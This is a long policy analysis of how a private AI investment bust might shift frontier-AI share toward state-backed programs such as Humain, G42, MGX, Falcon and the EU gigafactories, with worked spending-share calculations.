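# State-backed AI programs in the Gulf, Europe and elsewhere: would they gain from a private AI investment bust?

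## The private boom and the state-backed programs beside it

Frontier models are AI models at or near the highest general capability available at a given time. A small group of companies, most of them American, trains nearly all of them, and private money pays for most of the work. Several governments also finance AI programs of their own. The most prominent are in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, which can draw on oil wealth, and in the European Union, which has less cash but more companies and researchers. If private investors pulled out, these programs might account for a larger share of frontier models. They might also decline along with the companies whose chips, customers and technology they depend on. No such collapse had happened by early December 2026, so any answer has to be inferred from how private and state-backed programs work today.

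### How companies pay for frontier AI

The largest cost is compute, the computing power developers use to train models and run them for customers. The biggest buyers are the hyperscalers, companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google's parent Alphabet that run data centers on a vast scale, for their own use or to rent out.

For 2026, Amazon expects capital spending of $220 billion, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion, according to *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Together that is about $740 billion. SpaceX, which now includes the AI lab xAI, adds up to $88 billion, bringing the total to $828 billion. For comparison, the United States spends roughly $1 trillion a year on defense. Some of the corporate money goes to things other than AI, such as Amazon's warehouses, but data centers and chips have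 driven the rise in spending.

For years the hyperscalers paid for their building with cash from their businesses, but that cash no longer covers it. Free cash flow, the cash from operations left after capital spending, was negative in the third quarter of 2026 at four of the five companies that Quiroz-Gutierrez counted, all except Microsoft. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) calculated that in the previous quarter Google spent $1.15 on chips, land and other large purchases for every dollar of cash that came in. The company covered part of the gap by borrowing and selling stock. Negative free cash flow does not mean a company is close to insolvency, and Alphabet and Meta are still among the most profitable companies in history. But the pace of their building now depends partly on lenders and stock investors, who could become less willing to fund it.

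Much of the borrowing is ordinary. Hyperscalers sold more than $100 billion of bonds in 2025, according to *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026) from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks. Other borrowing stays off the hyperscalers' books. A separate company, often a joint venture, buys or builds a data center. Its sponsors put in some equity, and it borrows the rest from insurers and from private credit funds, which lend investors' money directly to companies. The hyperscaler takes a minority stake and signs a long lease, and its rent pays the interest. Economists at BIS call this "shadow borrowing" because the lease works much like a debt without appearing as one.

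Lenders may have misjudged the risk. Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees (2026), in *Financing the AI boom*, put outstanding private credit loans to AI-related companies at over $200 billion, up from near zero about a decade earlier. Lenders charged these companies 6.2 percentage points above the benchmark interest rate, compared with 6.1 points for other borrowers. They treated AI as an average risk, while stock investors priced the industry for exceptional growth. Aldasoro and colleagues conclude that either lenders underestimate the risk or shareholders overestimate the profits.

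Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle have committed to more than $3 trillion in future payments, much more than this year's spending, according to a Bloomberg count summarized in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion* (Stanciuc, 2026). About $1.3 trillion is for future leases and $1.9 trillion is for other orders. Alphabet alone accounts for over $1 trillion, nearly eight times its commitments a year earlier. Adding these sums to the annual figures above would be a mistake because the payments fall in later years, some of the leases run for 30 years, and part of the money is unrelated to data centers.

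Morgan Stanley reached a similar total in August for a slightly different set of companies. Drawing on that analysis, Axios' *Why Big Tech's AI spending is bigger than you think* (2026) notes that the parties could renegotiate their contracts. It also notes that suppliers and data center developers borrow against a hyperscaler's promise before the hyperscaler has paid them anything, so one commitment can support a second layer of debt. In a downturn, the contracts would therefore keep some construction going for a while, but any buyer who got out of one would pass the loss to a weaker company down the chain.

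The specialist labs are more exposed than the hyperscalers because they have no search engine or online store to fall back on. According to *The economics of the AI boom*, an undated analysis on a personal website, OpenAI has promised its suppliers roughly $1.15 trillion over the next decade and has raised more than $170 billion by selling shares. Suppliers bought some of those shares, with Amazon investing $50 billion and the chipmaker Nvidia $30 billion. Economists call this circular financing, because Nvidia's investment in a lab can return to Nvidia as revenue when the lab pays for computing on its chips. The arrangement works as long as someone other than these companies eventually pays for the AI.

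Anthropic's position is better documented, since the company filed to go public in October 2026. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, put its commitments at about $800 billion. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, pointed out that its customers can leave at any time. A stock market listing gives a lab another way to raise money, but it also ties the lab's funding more closely to investor sentiment. SpaceX went public in June, and Parekh expects OpenAI to follow next year.

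### What counts as a private bust

A private bust is a large fall, lasting a year or more, in the private equity, debt and corporate cash available to Western AI companies. A drop in share prices alone does not qualify. On October 30, 2026, companies in the Nasdaq 100 lost more than $1 trillion of market value, which Quiroz-Gutierrez traced partly to worry about AI spending and partly to a poor forecast from the chipmaker Intel. A one-day drop like that makes shareholders poorer on paper, but it doesn't take cash out of a company's account or cancel any orders.

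A long slide could still turn into a bust. If a lab's share price halves, it raises half as much money from the same number of new shares, or has to sell twice as many to raise the same amount. Lenders also tend to get nervous when shareholders do. *Progress and peril*, a chapter of BIS's 2026 annual report, shows that companies generally pay more to borrow when stocks fall. The chapter nonetheless treats a stock market correction and an investment bust as separate dangers. In its account, the bust begins when returns disappoint and financing suddenly dries up. A bust could also begin in the credit market, with share prices falling afterward.

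*The AI investment race* (2026), a BIS working paper, models how the boom could end badly. Companies competing for a few dominant positions spend early and heavily to get ahead. Under cautious assumptions, their total investment is about 50% above the efficient level. If revenue then disappoints, indebted companies have to sell equipment. Because AI hardware has few other uses, these forced sales push down its price and deepen everyone's losses. In the model, a larger boom leads to a worse bust. The model is calibrated and does not predict when a crash would happen. The forced sales matter for state-backed programs because a government with cash could buy the equipment.

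That assumes the government still has the cash. Aldasoro and colleagues found that when earlier investment booms ended, from Japanese commercial property to the dot-com companies, economic growth slowed by more than one percentage point on average. They judged the AI boom modest by historical standards, about half the size of the dot-com rise in technology investment relative to the economy. But their figures stop in 2025, and spending has climbed steeply since.

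### Two measures of frontier share

Frontier share is the portion of the leading models, or of the compute used for them, that belongs to a developer or a country. The two measures can differ widely. For example, an Emirati company might own a data center in Abu Dhabi and rent it to an American lab. Its chips raise the Emirati share of compute if they are counted by location or ownership, but the lab, as the tenant, decides what to train there, and the resulting model counts as American. Analysts often compare such sites in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s that would do the same work as a site's chips, which doesn't show who controls the compute.

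State-backed programs can also increase their share without building more. Suppose, with invented numbers, that private companies add 95 units of compute a year and state-backed programs add 5. If private additions fall to 45 and state-backed additions hold steady, the state-backed share of new compute doubles from 5% to 10%. The programs' share of all installed compute would rise much more slowly, because the chips already in private data centers would keep running. Their share of leading models might not rise at all, because the models private labs have already trained would still exist and state-backed developers would still have to match them.

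### The programs

A state-backed program is an AI effort that a government owns, funds in large part or steers. The term is broader than "sovereign AI", which Zabelin (2025) defined in *Sovereign AI*, a report for investors, as a nation's capacity to develop, deploy and govern AI independently, with control of everything from the chips to the applications. Neither the Gulf states nor the EU can do that today, since they all rely on American chip designs. Zabelin also distinguished between state money that comes through sovereign wealth funds (state-owned investment funds), spending that legislatures approve, and allocation by officials. The Gulf programs rely mainly on sovereign wealth funds and the EU on spending that legislatures approve, which affects how quickly each could act in a crisis.

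Abu Dhabi, the richest of the UAE's seven emirates, divides the work among several organizations. One is G42, its AI conglomerate. The sovereign wealth fund Mubadala is among G42's investors, and Microsoft holds a minority stake. G42 runs cloud services, sells AI applications and is building Stargate UAE, a very large data center campus. Semafor's *Gulf AI deals in 2025 reveal ambitious national strategies* (2025) reported that the campus's first phase was on schedule to open in 2026.

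MGX is an investment company whose founding partners are Mubadala and G42. It does not train its own models. It has invested in OpenAI and in Stargate, OpenAI's data center venture in the United States, and it led the $40 billion purchase of Aligned Data Centers with the asset manager BlackRock, as Ma recounts in *How Gulf Region Sovereign Wealth Funds Are Building Jensen Huang's AI Layer*. MGX paid only part of the $40 billion, which is what Amazon will spend in about ten weeks of 2026.

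The Abu Dhabi government funds its own research institute, the Technology Innovation Institute, which trains the Falcon models. The institute releases them as open-weight models, meaning anyone can download their trained parameters and run them. In January 2026 it launched an Arabic version, Falcon-H1 Arabic.

Saudi Arabia has put most of its effort into one company, Humain, which its Public Investment Fund launched in May 2025. The state oil company, Aramco, has since taken a minority stake. Humain builds data centers and trains an Arabic model, ALLaM. According to Ma, it plans to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips. The plan depends on continued funding from Riyadh and on US government licenses to export controlled chips.

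The smaller Gulf states mostly invest. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund has backed Anthropic and xAI and has a $20 billion infrastructure venture with the Canadian investor Brookfield, while Kuwait's has joined a data center partnership with BlackRock and Microsoft. These stakes, like MGX's in OpenAI, make it harder to separate the private boom from the state-backed programs. Gulf states already own some of the equity in American labs, and a bust would cut its value just when their funds might want to expand at home.

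Mistral, Europe's best-known AI developer, is by contrast only weakly state-backed. The Paris company, founded in 2023, trains its own models, many of them open-weight, and has begun to build data centers. Private investors own most of it and provide most of its capital. The French public investment bank Bpifrance has a small holding, and the French government supports the company politically.

The EU's own contribution is a plan, announced by the European Commission in February 2025, for AI gigafactories, which are very large computing sites for training and running advanced models. Groups of companies and public bodies would build and run the sites, and the EU, member states and private investors would share the cost. The gigafactories would supply compute to developers such as Mistral but would not be labs themselves.

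The table is ordered from full state ownership to mostly private ownership. The order in the middle is approximate, because Abu Dhabi's state funds and companies own parts of one another.

| Program | Owners | Who pays | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology Innovation Institute (UAE) | Abu Dhabi government | Abu Dhabi government | Trains the Falcon models |
| Humain (Saudi Arabia) | Public Investment Fund; Aramco as minority owner | Mainly its state owners, with outside partners | Builds data centers, trains models |
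| MGX (UAE) | Mubadala and G42 as founding partners | Abu Dhabi funds and co-investors | Invests in labs and data centers |
| G42 (UAE) | Abu Dhabi investors, including Mubadala; Microsoft as minority owner | Owners, partners and customers | Builds data centers, sells AI services |
| AI gigafactories (EU) | Planned groups of companies and public bodies | EU, member states and private investors | Would supply compute to developers |
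| Mistral (France) | Mostly private investors; small public stake | Private investors, lenders and customers | Trains models, has begun to build data centers |

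## Three views of what a bust would do to state-backed programs

Writers disagree about who would gain from an AI crash. Some expect governments to gain because they can keep spending when investors stop. Others expect state-backed programs to decline along with the American companies they depend on. A third view is that the Gulf states would own more of the data centers and company shares behind American AI, but would not train any of its leading models. Nearly all of this writing is opinion, and much of it is about the boom rather than a bust, so each argument here is partly a reconstruction.

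### The case that states would gain

Private investors leave AI when returns look doubtful, but governments can have other reasons to stay. Ma argued in April 2026 that the Gulf's data centers are the middle layers of national AI systems that run from power plants to applications, and that governments will not abandon them when conditions worsen. Leicht, a Carnegie fellow who writes about AI policy, observes in *The Moonshot* that companies just short of the frontier see no business case for being second-best. xAI, for example, now rents compute to its rival Anthropic. A government that wanted its own model for security reasons might fund a second-best one anyway.

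Governments may also be able to wait longer. Ma quotes Yasir al-Rumayyan, the governor of Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund, telling a summit in Miami, "We measure our returns not in quarters, but in decades." Mohanad Yakout, a market analyst interviewed for MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *The Middle East AI Economy is Facing Its First Stress Test*, expects Gulf governments to restructure or merge failed projects and stay in the sector. These governments judge AI partly by jobs, skills and economic diversification, which take years to appear. In its outlook for 2026, the bank Standard Chartered credits Gulf funds with supporting the valuations of AI companies by accepting long payback periods (summarized in John (2026), *Gulf capital emerges as shock absorber for AI valuations*).

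The war with Iran partly tested these claims. Iranian drones struck Amazon facilities in Bahrain and the UAE on March 1, 2026. By Ma's count, the strikes affected three of the Gulf's 233 data centers, and a week later Brookfield confirmed its $20 billion venture with Qatar. This suggests that Gulf governments and their partners don't drop AI plans at the first shock. But customers still wanted the computing after the strikes, so the episode doesn't show how these programs would fare in a private bust, which might drive customers away while leaving the buildings intact.

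Staying power alone would only keep the programs where they are, so to grow they would have to buy assets during the slump. Bego (2026), in *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment*, a paper for the British foreign-policy institute Chatham House, describes a possible "second-mover advantage". Countries that built little during the boom would own fewer useless assets when it ended, and they could buy computing power from companies that had built too much. Bego cites the dot-com crash, which left idle infrastructure that others could buy at low prices. The forced sales in the BIS model of an investment race would create similar opportunities for buyers. Waits for turbines and transformers would presumably shorten too.

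The Gulf is well placed to use anything it bought in a bust. Experts interviewed by Transformer, a publication about AI, said the UAE and Saudi Arabia have a record of building power plants quickly and have plenty of money to invest in new industries. Skilled engineers are scarcer, and Bego calls the shortage one of the main barriers for companies that want to build or use AI. Layoffs at American labs would make some engineers available.

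Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament now at Stanford University, makes the European version of the argument in the Financial Times article *Europe must be ready when the AI bubble bursts* (2025). She expects a crash to lower valuations, free up talent and make customers question whether they need the most expensive systems. She suggests Europe could instead sell products such as diagnostic tools for hospitals and manufacturing software trained on engineering data. Angelini (2025), in *La «bolla dell'AI» può scoppiare. E per l'Ue può essere un'occasione*, welcomes the idea but points to the usual obstacle, that the EU would have to act as one and not as 27 countries.

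Merritt, founder of the think tank Friends of Europe, is bolder. In *How Europe's AI tortoise might overtake the US hare*, he imagines a meltdown that sets Silicon Valley back for years while Europe catches up and possibly overtakes it. He also calls Europe's digital record dismal and says the EU has no clear AI strategy. In *Why Europe could benefit from the end of the AI hype*, Hullin and Schwab (2026) think the greater danger is that Europe copies the bubble late, and advise against subsidizing scale and speed. So the Europeans who are most hopeful about a crash mostly don't want to use it to chase the frontier. If Schaake is right, Europe might have a larger share of useful AI without having more leading models than it does today.

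The argument that patience and bargains together would lead state-backed developers to produce more frontier models is reconstructed from these writers' premises, and none of them makes all of it. Ma and Yakout defend the Gulf's staying power, Bego describes the bargains, and Schaake is interested in applied AI.

Bego acknowledges the obvious weakness in this view, which is that the surviving American companies could buy the cheap chips and hire the engineers themselves. In *Bubble Politics*, written in about August 2025, Leicht doubts that a crash would hit the leading developers hardest. Their valuations would fall, but he thinks they had already secured most of the money for the next few years of construction, and that many of their researchers are there out of conviction and wouldn't leave for better pay. The commitments have grown enormously since he wrote, which strengthens his point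 about construction but also gives the companies much larger bills to pay in a slump.

China would be another rival for whatever the Americans gave up. Chatham House's *How an AI bubble bursting could erode US tech dominance* (2025) presents it as the country best placed to profit, because it mixes state and private funding and its cheap open models could win over customers that Western companies neglect when money is short. Pranoy Jainendran reaches the same conclusion in a commentary for ORF Middle East, a research institute. Washington might step in as well. Bego suggests that AI companies short of private money would present themselves as strategically indispensable, and that governments might take over some of the spending on infrastructure. A program funded by Washington would also be state-backed and would compete with Abu Dhabi and Brussels for the same chips and people.

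### The case that they would fall too

State money protects a program from nervous shareholders, but the program still needs suppliers and customers. Utkarsha Mahajan, a doctoral researcher writing in the Indian magazine The Week (2026), argues that state investment would cushion China against a crash but its access to chips would remain vulnerable. If a bust left fewer and more cautious hardware companies, Mahajan argues, chips could become harder to get. The argument also applies to the Gulf states and the EU, which have public money and depend on foreign chips, but with less force because they are on better terms with the United States.

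Powers (2026), in *Nvidia in the Gulf*, traces the Gulf's dependence on its American partners through those companies' debts. Oracle borrowed billions to build data centers that OpenAI promised to lease. OpenAI can pay the rent only if it keeps raising money from investors such as Nvidia and SoftBank. OpenAI, Nvidia and SoftBank are also partners in Stargate UAE, alongside G42 and the network equipment maker Cisco. If OpenAI couldn't raise the money for its American leases, it would probably struggle to pay for its Emirati ones too. Powers concludes that trouble at the American partners could damage both the Gulf's finances and its plans for national AI systems.

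The Gulf's shares in American labs would lose value at the same time. Humain invested $3 billion in xAI before SpaceX absorbed it, and in 2024 Mubadala bought a large part of the Anthropic stake held by FTX, the bankrupt crypto exchange.

Gulf funds might also spend their remaining cash in America. Powers notes that the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority helped save Citigroup in the 2008 financial crisis, and reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has sought $50 billion or more from Gulf funds since early 2026. In a bust, such requests would become more urgent, and a fund that already held shares in a failing lab would have a reason to rescue it. The money would keep an American developer at the frontier instead of building up an Emirati or Saudi one.

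Waiting is also more expensive with chips than with most infrastructure. An airport that stands half empty for three years is still useful afterward, but newer chips may surpass today's best within five to seven years, by Powers's estimate. A three-year slump would therefore use up about half of the competitive life of today's chips. Saudi Arabia is building for rapid growth. Powers cites an S&P projection that the power load of the kingdom's data centers will grow 29% a year between 2024 and 2030, more than a fourfold increase. If customers didn't arrive at the same pace, the state would be paying for idle machines that were losing value.

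In *Geopolitical balancing act*, an article in a small left-wing British weekly, Mather (2025) suspects that the Gulf's AI cities reflect the same speculative optimism as the boom. If so, the governments' motive depends more on the market than Ma supposes. Mather offers little direct evidence of what officials believe, but Yakout, who is much friendlier to the projects, also thinks they will last only if they find paying private customers.

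The gloomiest view of Europe's prospects comes from Bertoldi and Buti (2026) in *The AI Boom Is America's Bubble and Europe's Problem*, written for a policy institute at Bocconi University. They argue that the United States would keep using most of the data centers built during the boom. Other countries would suffer through trade and financial markets without that infrastructure to fall back on, and the crash might wipe out the little they had built. Economists at the European Central Bank also expect a Wall Street correction to spread to European markets because the two have moved together in the past, according to TechSpot's *European Central Bank warns AI bubble burst could trigger systemic fallout*. Mistral would be vulnerable because most of its funding is private.

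Mahajan, by contrast, considers the EU comparatively insulated because it never fully took part in the boom. The two positions are compatible, because Europeans have less AI wealth to lose. A crash might therefore do less damage to their economy than to the American one and still ruin the few European companies trying to catch up. For frontier AI development, the fate of those companies matters more than the damage to the wider economy.

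### The case that the Gulf would gain as a landlord

In *The Landlord Question*, Marks describes Saudi Arabia as moving toward becoming an AI landlord. It would provide the land, the building and the power, and a tenant would bring the chips, the models and the customers. Techweez (2026), a technology news site, applies the same image to the whole Gulf. This division isn't always clear, since Humain and G42 buy chips themselves, but the tenant still decides what to train on them.

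Marks's reasons for expecting this outcome are mostly commercial. Saudi cloud companies pay about 4.8 cents per kilowatt-hour for electricity, while American industry pays close to 9 cents. A Saudi research center estimates that the difference lowers the lifetime cost of a data center by 30%, which is a good basis for a rental business. But American labs have already contracted for most of their training compute through 2027, and they have legal reasons to be wary of training abroad. No one has settled whose law would govern a model that an American lab trained in Riyadh, or whether Washington could demand information about it. As a result, the Gulf has attracted far more contracts for running finished models for customers (inference) than for training.

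Marks was writing about the boom, so applying the argument to a bust takes some reconstruction. A lab short of cash would look for cheaper computing, which the Gulf could offer. Gulf funds could buy data centers and shares in labs at reduced prices, which requires money but no research team. Existing tenants would tend to stay, since moving their data and customers is expensive. The Gulf's share of compute would rise, whether measured by location or ownership, while its share of leading models would stay about the same.

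xAI's rental deal with Anthropic supports this case. xAI had chips, money and experienced researchers, and it still found it worthwhile to become another lab's landlord. If that happened to an American developer, a Gulf company with a shorter record could easily go the same way. The Austrian institute oiip goes further and argues that no country outside the United States and China can secure independent access to every layer of AI, whatever it spends. The Middle East Institute expects Gulf sites to extend the reach of American AI if Washington controls the rules, chips and software, though it thinks the Gulf states could take a longer route with help from Beijing.

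A bust would put the rental business at risk too. Marks already doubts that there are enough Western customers to fill the planned sites, and Humain wants to expand from 1.9 gigawatts of capacity in 2030 to 6 gigawatts in 2034. A struggling lab might move to the Gulf to save money, or it might cancel its most distant sites first. Rents would fall everywhere as the owners of idle American data centers looked for tenants.

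The Gulf and Europe could also compete. In *Bubble Politics*, Leicht points out that investors are betting on two incompatible futures. In one, a few places with cheap power run AI for the whole world, which would suit the UAE. In the other, every country insists on its own computing, which would suit Europe's planned gigafactories. A bust might force investors to choose, and one group of programs would then lose even if state-backed programs as a whole gained.

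If tenants did leave, Gulf states could use the empty data centers to train their own models. Marks sees Singapore and Ireland as two examples of what a host country can become. Singapore spent 30 years turning its position in semiconductors into expertise by investing in universities, talent and local chip designers. Ireland has hosted American cloud companies for decades but has gained little technical depth. A slump of two or three years would give the Gulf cheap machines, but hardly enough time to do what Singapore did.

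### How much the share could move

The effect of a bust on spending shares is simple to calculate, although the figure for state-backed spending is a guess. Suppose private spending is $740 billion a year, the sum of the 2026 plans of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta, and state-backed programs spend $30 billion. The state-backed share is then $30 billion divided by $770 billion, or about 4%.

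| Private spending | State-backed spending (assumed) | Total | State-backed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| $740 billion | $30 billion | $770 billion | 3.9% |
| $370 billion (down 50%) | $30 billion | $400 billion | 7.5% |
| $148 billion (down 80%) | $30 billion | $178 billion | 16.9% |
| $148 billion (down 80%) | $15 billion (down 50%) | $163 billion | 9.2% |

In the last row, state-backed programs lose half their money but still more than double their share, because the share rises whenever state spending falls by a smaller percentage than private spending. If private spending fell by 80%, governments would have to cut their own spending below $6 billion before their share dropped below its starting level. To show that the share would fall, pessimists such as Powers would have to show that the Gulf programs would suffer more than American companies. Bertoldi and Buti make that claim about Europe,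 writing that only the strongest would survive.

The $30 billion figure could be far off. Sovereign investors worldwide put $66 billion into AI and digital projects in 2025, according to figures that Ma cites. Techweez attributes $12.9 billion of it to Mubadala, $6 billion to Kuwait's fund and $4 billion to Qatar's. If we use $66 billion instead, the share starts at 8.2% and reaches 30.8% after an 80% fall in private spending. But the $66 billion includes ordinary digital projects, and some of it went to American companies, where it helped fund what is counted in the table as private spending. The $740 billion figure is also imprecise, since it includes warehouses and leaves out Oracle and SpaceX.

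Adding Chinese state spending to the total also lowers the Gulf and European share. Bego cites an estimate that the Chinese government provided about $56 billion of the $98 billion invested in AI there in 2025. If that $56 billion held steady through an 80% fall in Western private spending, it would make up 23.9% of the combined total. The assumed Gulf and European money would make up 12.8%, down from 16.9% in the table.

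State-backed programs' share of installed compute would change more slowly than their share of new spending. Bego reports that in mid-2025 about 75% of the world's high-performing chip clusters were in the United States and 15% were in China, leaving roughly a tenth for everyone else. Suppose that the world's installed compute equals two years of spending at the pre-bust rate, or $1,540 billion, of which state-backed programs own $60 billion, or 3.9%. After a year in which private companies spend $148 billion and state-backed programs spend $30 billion, the programs would account for 16.9% of new spending but only 5.2% of installed compute. After three such years, they would own 7.2%. Their actual share would rise somewhat faster, because new chips deliver more computing per dollar and owners retire old ones.

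Buying used equipment would raise the programs' share of the installed base faster. If they spent their $30 billion on chips from distressed sellers at a third of the original price, they would then own $150 billion of the installed base at original cost, or 8.9%, after a single year. The purchase would transfer ownership of existing chips without adding to the world's supply. If the chips stayed in American buildings or needed an export license to leave, little else might change.

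This is one way a larger share can go with less total progress. In the third row of the table, the state-backed share more than quadruples while total spending falls by 77%. Progress might slow by less than that, because research would continue on the chips already installed and better methods can partly make up for less hardware.

A larger share of spending may not produce even one frontier model, either. In an interview with Tom Reed, Leicht estimated that a group of allied democracies would need about $500 billion over four years to build their own frontier models. That is $125 billion a year, more than four times the assumed $30 billion. Abu Dhabi, Riyadh and the Europeans would also be splitting that $30 billion. Cheap chips would reduce the cost, and slower progress at the frontier would make it easier to catch up. Even so, several programs that each had a few percent of the world's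 spending could all fall short.

### Why the cause of the bust matters

Investors could leave because AI had disappointed them, or because they had paid too much for something that worked. Chatham House's 2025 commentary on a burst bubble claims both that language models were reaching a plateau and that companies had no clear route to profit. Rapid progress in 2026 has made the first claim out of date, but a future plateau could still trigger a bust. The profit problem doesn't depend on a plateau. *The future of alignment if LLMs are a bubble* explains that AI could transform the economy and still not earn its developers enough to justify their investment. Thornhill (2025), in *AI's double bubble trouble*, distinguishes industrial bubbles, which can be useful, from purely financial ones, and thinks the AI boom is probably both.

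If AI proved less useful than expected, governments would lose much of their own reason to invest. Saudi Arabia wants AI to help replace oil income, but AI couldn't do that without raising productivity, however long the Public Investment Fund was willing to wait. Some motives would survive, such as keeping sensitive data in the country or having models that work well in Arabic, but these don't require a frontier model. Governments would therefore have little reason to buy chips, even though chips would be very cheap.

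If AI worked but investors had put too much money into it, governments would still have a reason to invest, but so would other buyers. The optimists' case depends on this situation, which is close to the one Leicht describes, in which a bubble bursts despite real technical progress. Alphabet and Microsoft would still have profitable businesses and a use for cheap chips, and so would Chinese companies, as far as export rules let them buy. This competition would make the bargains smaller and briefer. State-backed buyers would do best after lenders had panicked and before the hyperscalers had recovered, which favors a fund that can decide in weeks over a legislature that needs a year.

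A bust could also start with a technical advance that made expensive hardware unnecessary. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek caused a brief panic with a model that was only modestly behind the American leaders and relatively cheap to train. Bego thinks a burst bubble could shift the market toward such models permanently, and Jainendran warns that more efficient methods could make whole data centers redundant. Developers with small budgets, such as Mistral or the Technology Innovation Institute, would then find it more affordable to build models near the frontier, while Humain and G42 would own data centers that fewer customers needed. The Gulf has both kinds of program, so it could gain in model development but lose on its data centers. Chinese companies would probably gain more than any of these programs, since they already make many of the best cheap models.

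Governments might also take falling share prices as proof that AI had failed, even if the technology was still improving. Leicht worries about this mainly in Washington, but the risk seems at least as great in Europe, where ministers would have to defend AI subsidies in the middle of a crash. Gulf rulers face less public opposition and could more easily stick to their plans, whether or not those plans were sound.

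### The facts in dispute

Much of the disagreement is about whether state-backed spending would shrink by a smaller percentage than private spending. In the Gulf, this depends on oil income, the cost of the war and competing claims on the sovereign wealth funds, which Semafor reported governments might use to cover deficits. In Europe, it depends on whether public money could go ahead without the private money meant to accompany it. If Gulf funding and European public spending both held up, the case that the programs would fall too would be much weaker.

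Developing AI, unlike owning it, requires control over how the chips are used. A Gulf company with cheap chips could train its own models only if American export licenses and its contracts with tenants allowed it to. If they didn't, a bust could make the Gulf a much larger owner of compute while companies in San Francisco still chose what to train.

The programs would also need people who know how to build a leading model. Powers notes that Gulf companies offer very high salaries and still have trouble filling positions. If the teams behind Falcon, ALLaM and Mistral's models are close to the frontier, a few years of cheap chips and available engineers might be enough for them to reach it. If they are far behind, the programs would probably earn more by renting out the extra compute than by using it themselves.

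## Whether Gulf states would keep paying

Abu Dhabi is rich enough to keep spending on AI through a private bust lasting several years. Saudi Arabia could keep Humain running but would probably scale back the company's announced plans, because the government already runs a budget deficit and its sovereign wealth fund wants the companies it owns to raise more money elsewhere. Both governments also depend more on private investors than the idea of patient state capital suggests, and much of Abu Dhabi's AI money goes to American labs.

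### Humain's money

State money has paid for most of Humain's growth since its launch in May 2025, but the Public Investment Fund now wants to contribute less. *Saudi AI giant races to fund data center expansion* (Hancock, 2026) quotes a debt adviser at the consultancy Alvarez & Marsal who says the fund has been explicit that its companies must rely less on state money. The fund has about $900 billion of assets but can't spend all of it, and Humain competes for the cash with Saudi Arabia's other large projects.

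Humain is therefore seeking outside investors. Its chief executive, Tareq Amin, said in October 2025 that he aimed to list the company's shares in Saudi Arabia and New York by 2029, and by September 2026 he was assembling a team to prepare for the listing. Asharq Bloomberg's *From launch to IPO* (2026) notes that Humain has not announced a firm timetable or the size of the offering. The company also wants local and foreign investors to put $2.5 billion into a fund for new data centers.

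The money agreed so far comes from the Saudi state. Aramco announced in October 2025 that it would buy into Humain and completed the purchase of a 49% stake at the start of November 2026, according to Arab News' *Aramco closes $2.6bn deal for 49% stake in Humain* (2026). The Public Investment Fund keeps the other 51%. Aramco is contributing about $2.6 billion in cash during 2026, along with computing and digital assets, as Abdel Azim (2026) reports in *Saudi Aramco acquires 49% of HUMAIN with $2.6 billion cash injection*. The deal takes some of the funding burden off the Public Investment Fund, but it doesn't make Humain less dependent on oil, because Aramco's cash rises and falls with the oil price, just as the government's does.

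A week later Humain signed $667 million of loans with the National Infrastructure Fund, a state lender. The loans will pay for chips, substations and grid connections, according to Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026). They are the first under a January plan to lend up to $1.2 billion toward 250 megawatts of data centers. Humain will find the loans difficult to repay without paying customers.

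| Source | Amount | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Aramco | $2.6 billion in cash | Deal closed, payable during 2026 |
| National Infrastructure Fund, signed loans | $667 million | Agreed in November |
| National Infrastructure Fund, rest of the January plan | Up to $533 million | Outlined, not yet signed |
| New data center fund | $2.5 billion | Seeking investors |
| Share listing | Not announced | Aim is 2029 |

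The two firm amounts in the table total about $3.3 billion. Humain plans to have 3 gigawatts of capacity by 2030. Its target was still 1.9 gigawatts in September, and the increase may reflect the assets that Aramco brought. Either target is large for Saudi Arabia, where all data centers combined had 467 megawatts in early 2026.

Alexander (2026), in *Gulf States Retain Advantages in the AI Race Despite War*, a paper for Rice University's Baker Institute, estimates that a gigawatt costs $10 billion to $20 billion or more. At that price, 3 gigawatts would cost $30 billion to $60 billion, and the $3.3 billion would pay for 5% to 11% of it. Adding the unsigned loans and the $2.5 billion fund raises the share to between 10% and 21%. These figures leave out whatever the Public Investment Fund has already put in, as well as contributions from partners such as Amazon and the data center company AirTrunk,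 which have announced joint projects worth $8 billion. But these partners and the investors in the new fund would be the most likely to pull out in a private bust.

The Saudi state could make up the difference. Spread over four years, $30 billion to $60 billion is $7.5 billion to $15 billion a year, or 2% to 4% of the $371 billion that the government plans to spend in 2027, according to Xinhua's *Saudi Arabia approves 2027 budget, projects narrower deficit* (2026). Borrowing the full annual amount would increase the deficit planned for 2027 by 15% to 29%. A country with moderate debts can afford that, but the government would have to put AI ahead of many other projects.

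Saudi Arabia has cut favored projects before. Its 2027 budget reduces capital spending, partly because the government has scaled back some of the gigaprojects, its enormous construction schemes, according to *The 2027 Saudi Budget* from the Arab Gulf States Institute, a research organization in Washington. The Public Investment Fund has also sold its shares in Nvidia and Microsoft, according to Alexander's reading of its filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The fund may have had good reasons to sell, but an investor with a horizon of decades would not normally buy and sell Nvidia shares within a few years.

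A private bust would damage Humain's plans most if it came before the listing. As Hancock's adviser points out, a company that lists in 2029 will still be building, with most of its spending ahead of it. Investors in a depressed market would be reluctant to fund that. Humain is also planning a venture fund of $10 billion or more that will invest only in companies that agree to use Saudi data centers or employ people in the kingdom. This is a way to buy customers, much as Nvidia invests in labs that buy its chips. It could work well in a slump, when start-ups would accept almost any condition, but the fund would first have to raise the money.

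### What Gulf funds own in the labs

Abu Dhabi needs outside money less, but G42 has considered raising billions of dollars and has held early talks with US companies about selling them a majority stake. An expert interviewed by Hancock attributes this partly to American chip rules, which would favor a company with American owners. Abu Dhabi's funds have been buying shares in American labs for more than two years.

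The size of these holdings is hard to establish. Alexander found that the Gulf funds publish what they have invested in individual companies only when regulators require it, as with the Saudi filings. Most of what outsiders know comes from the labs' announcements and the press. The table lists the main stakes in AI developers that investors bought, as compiled by Alexander. They may have sold some since.

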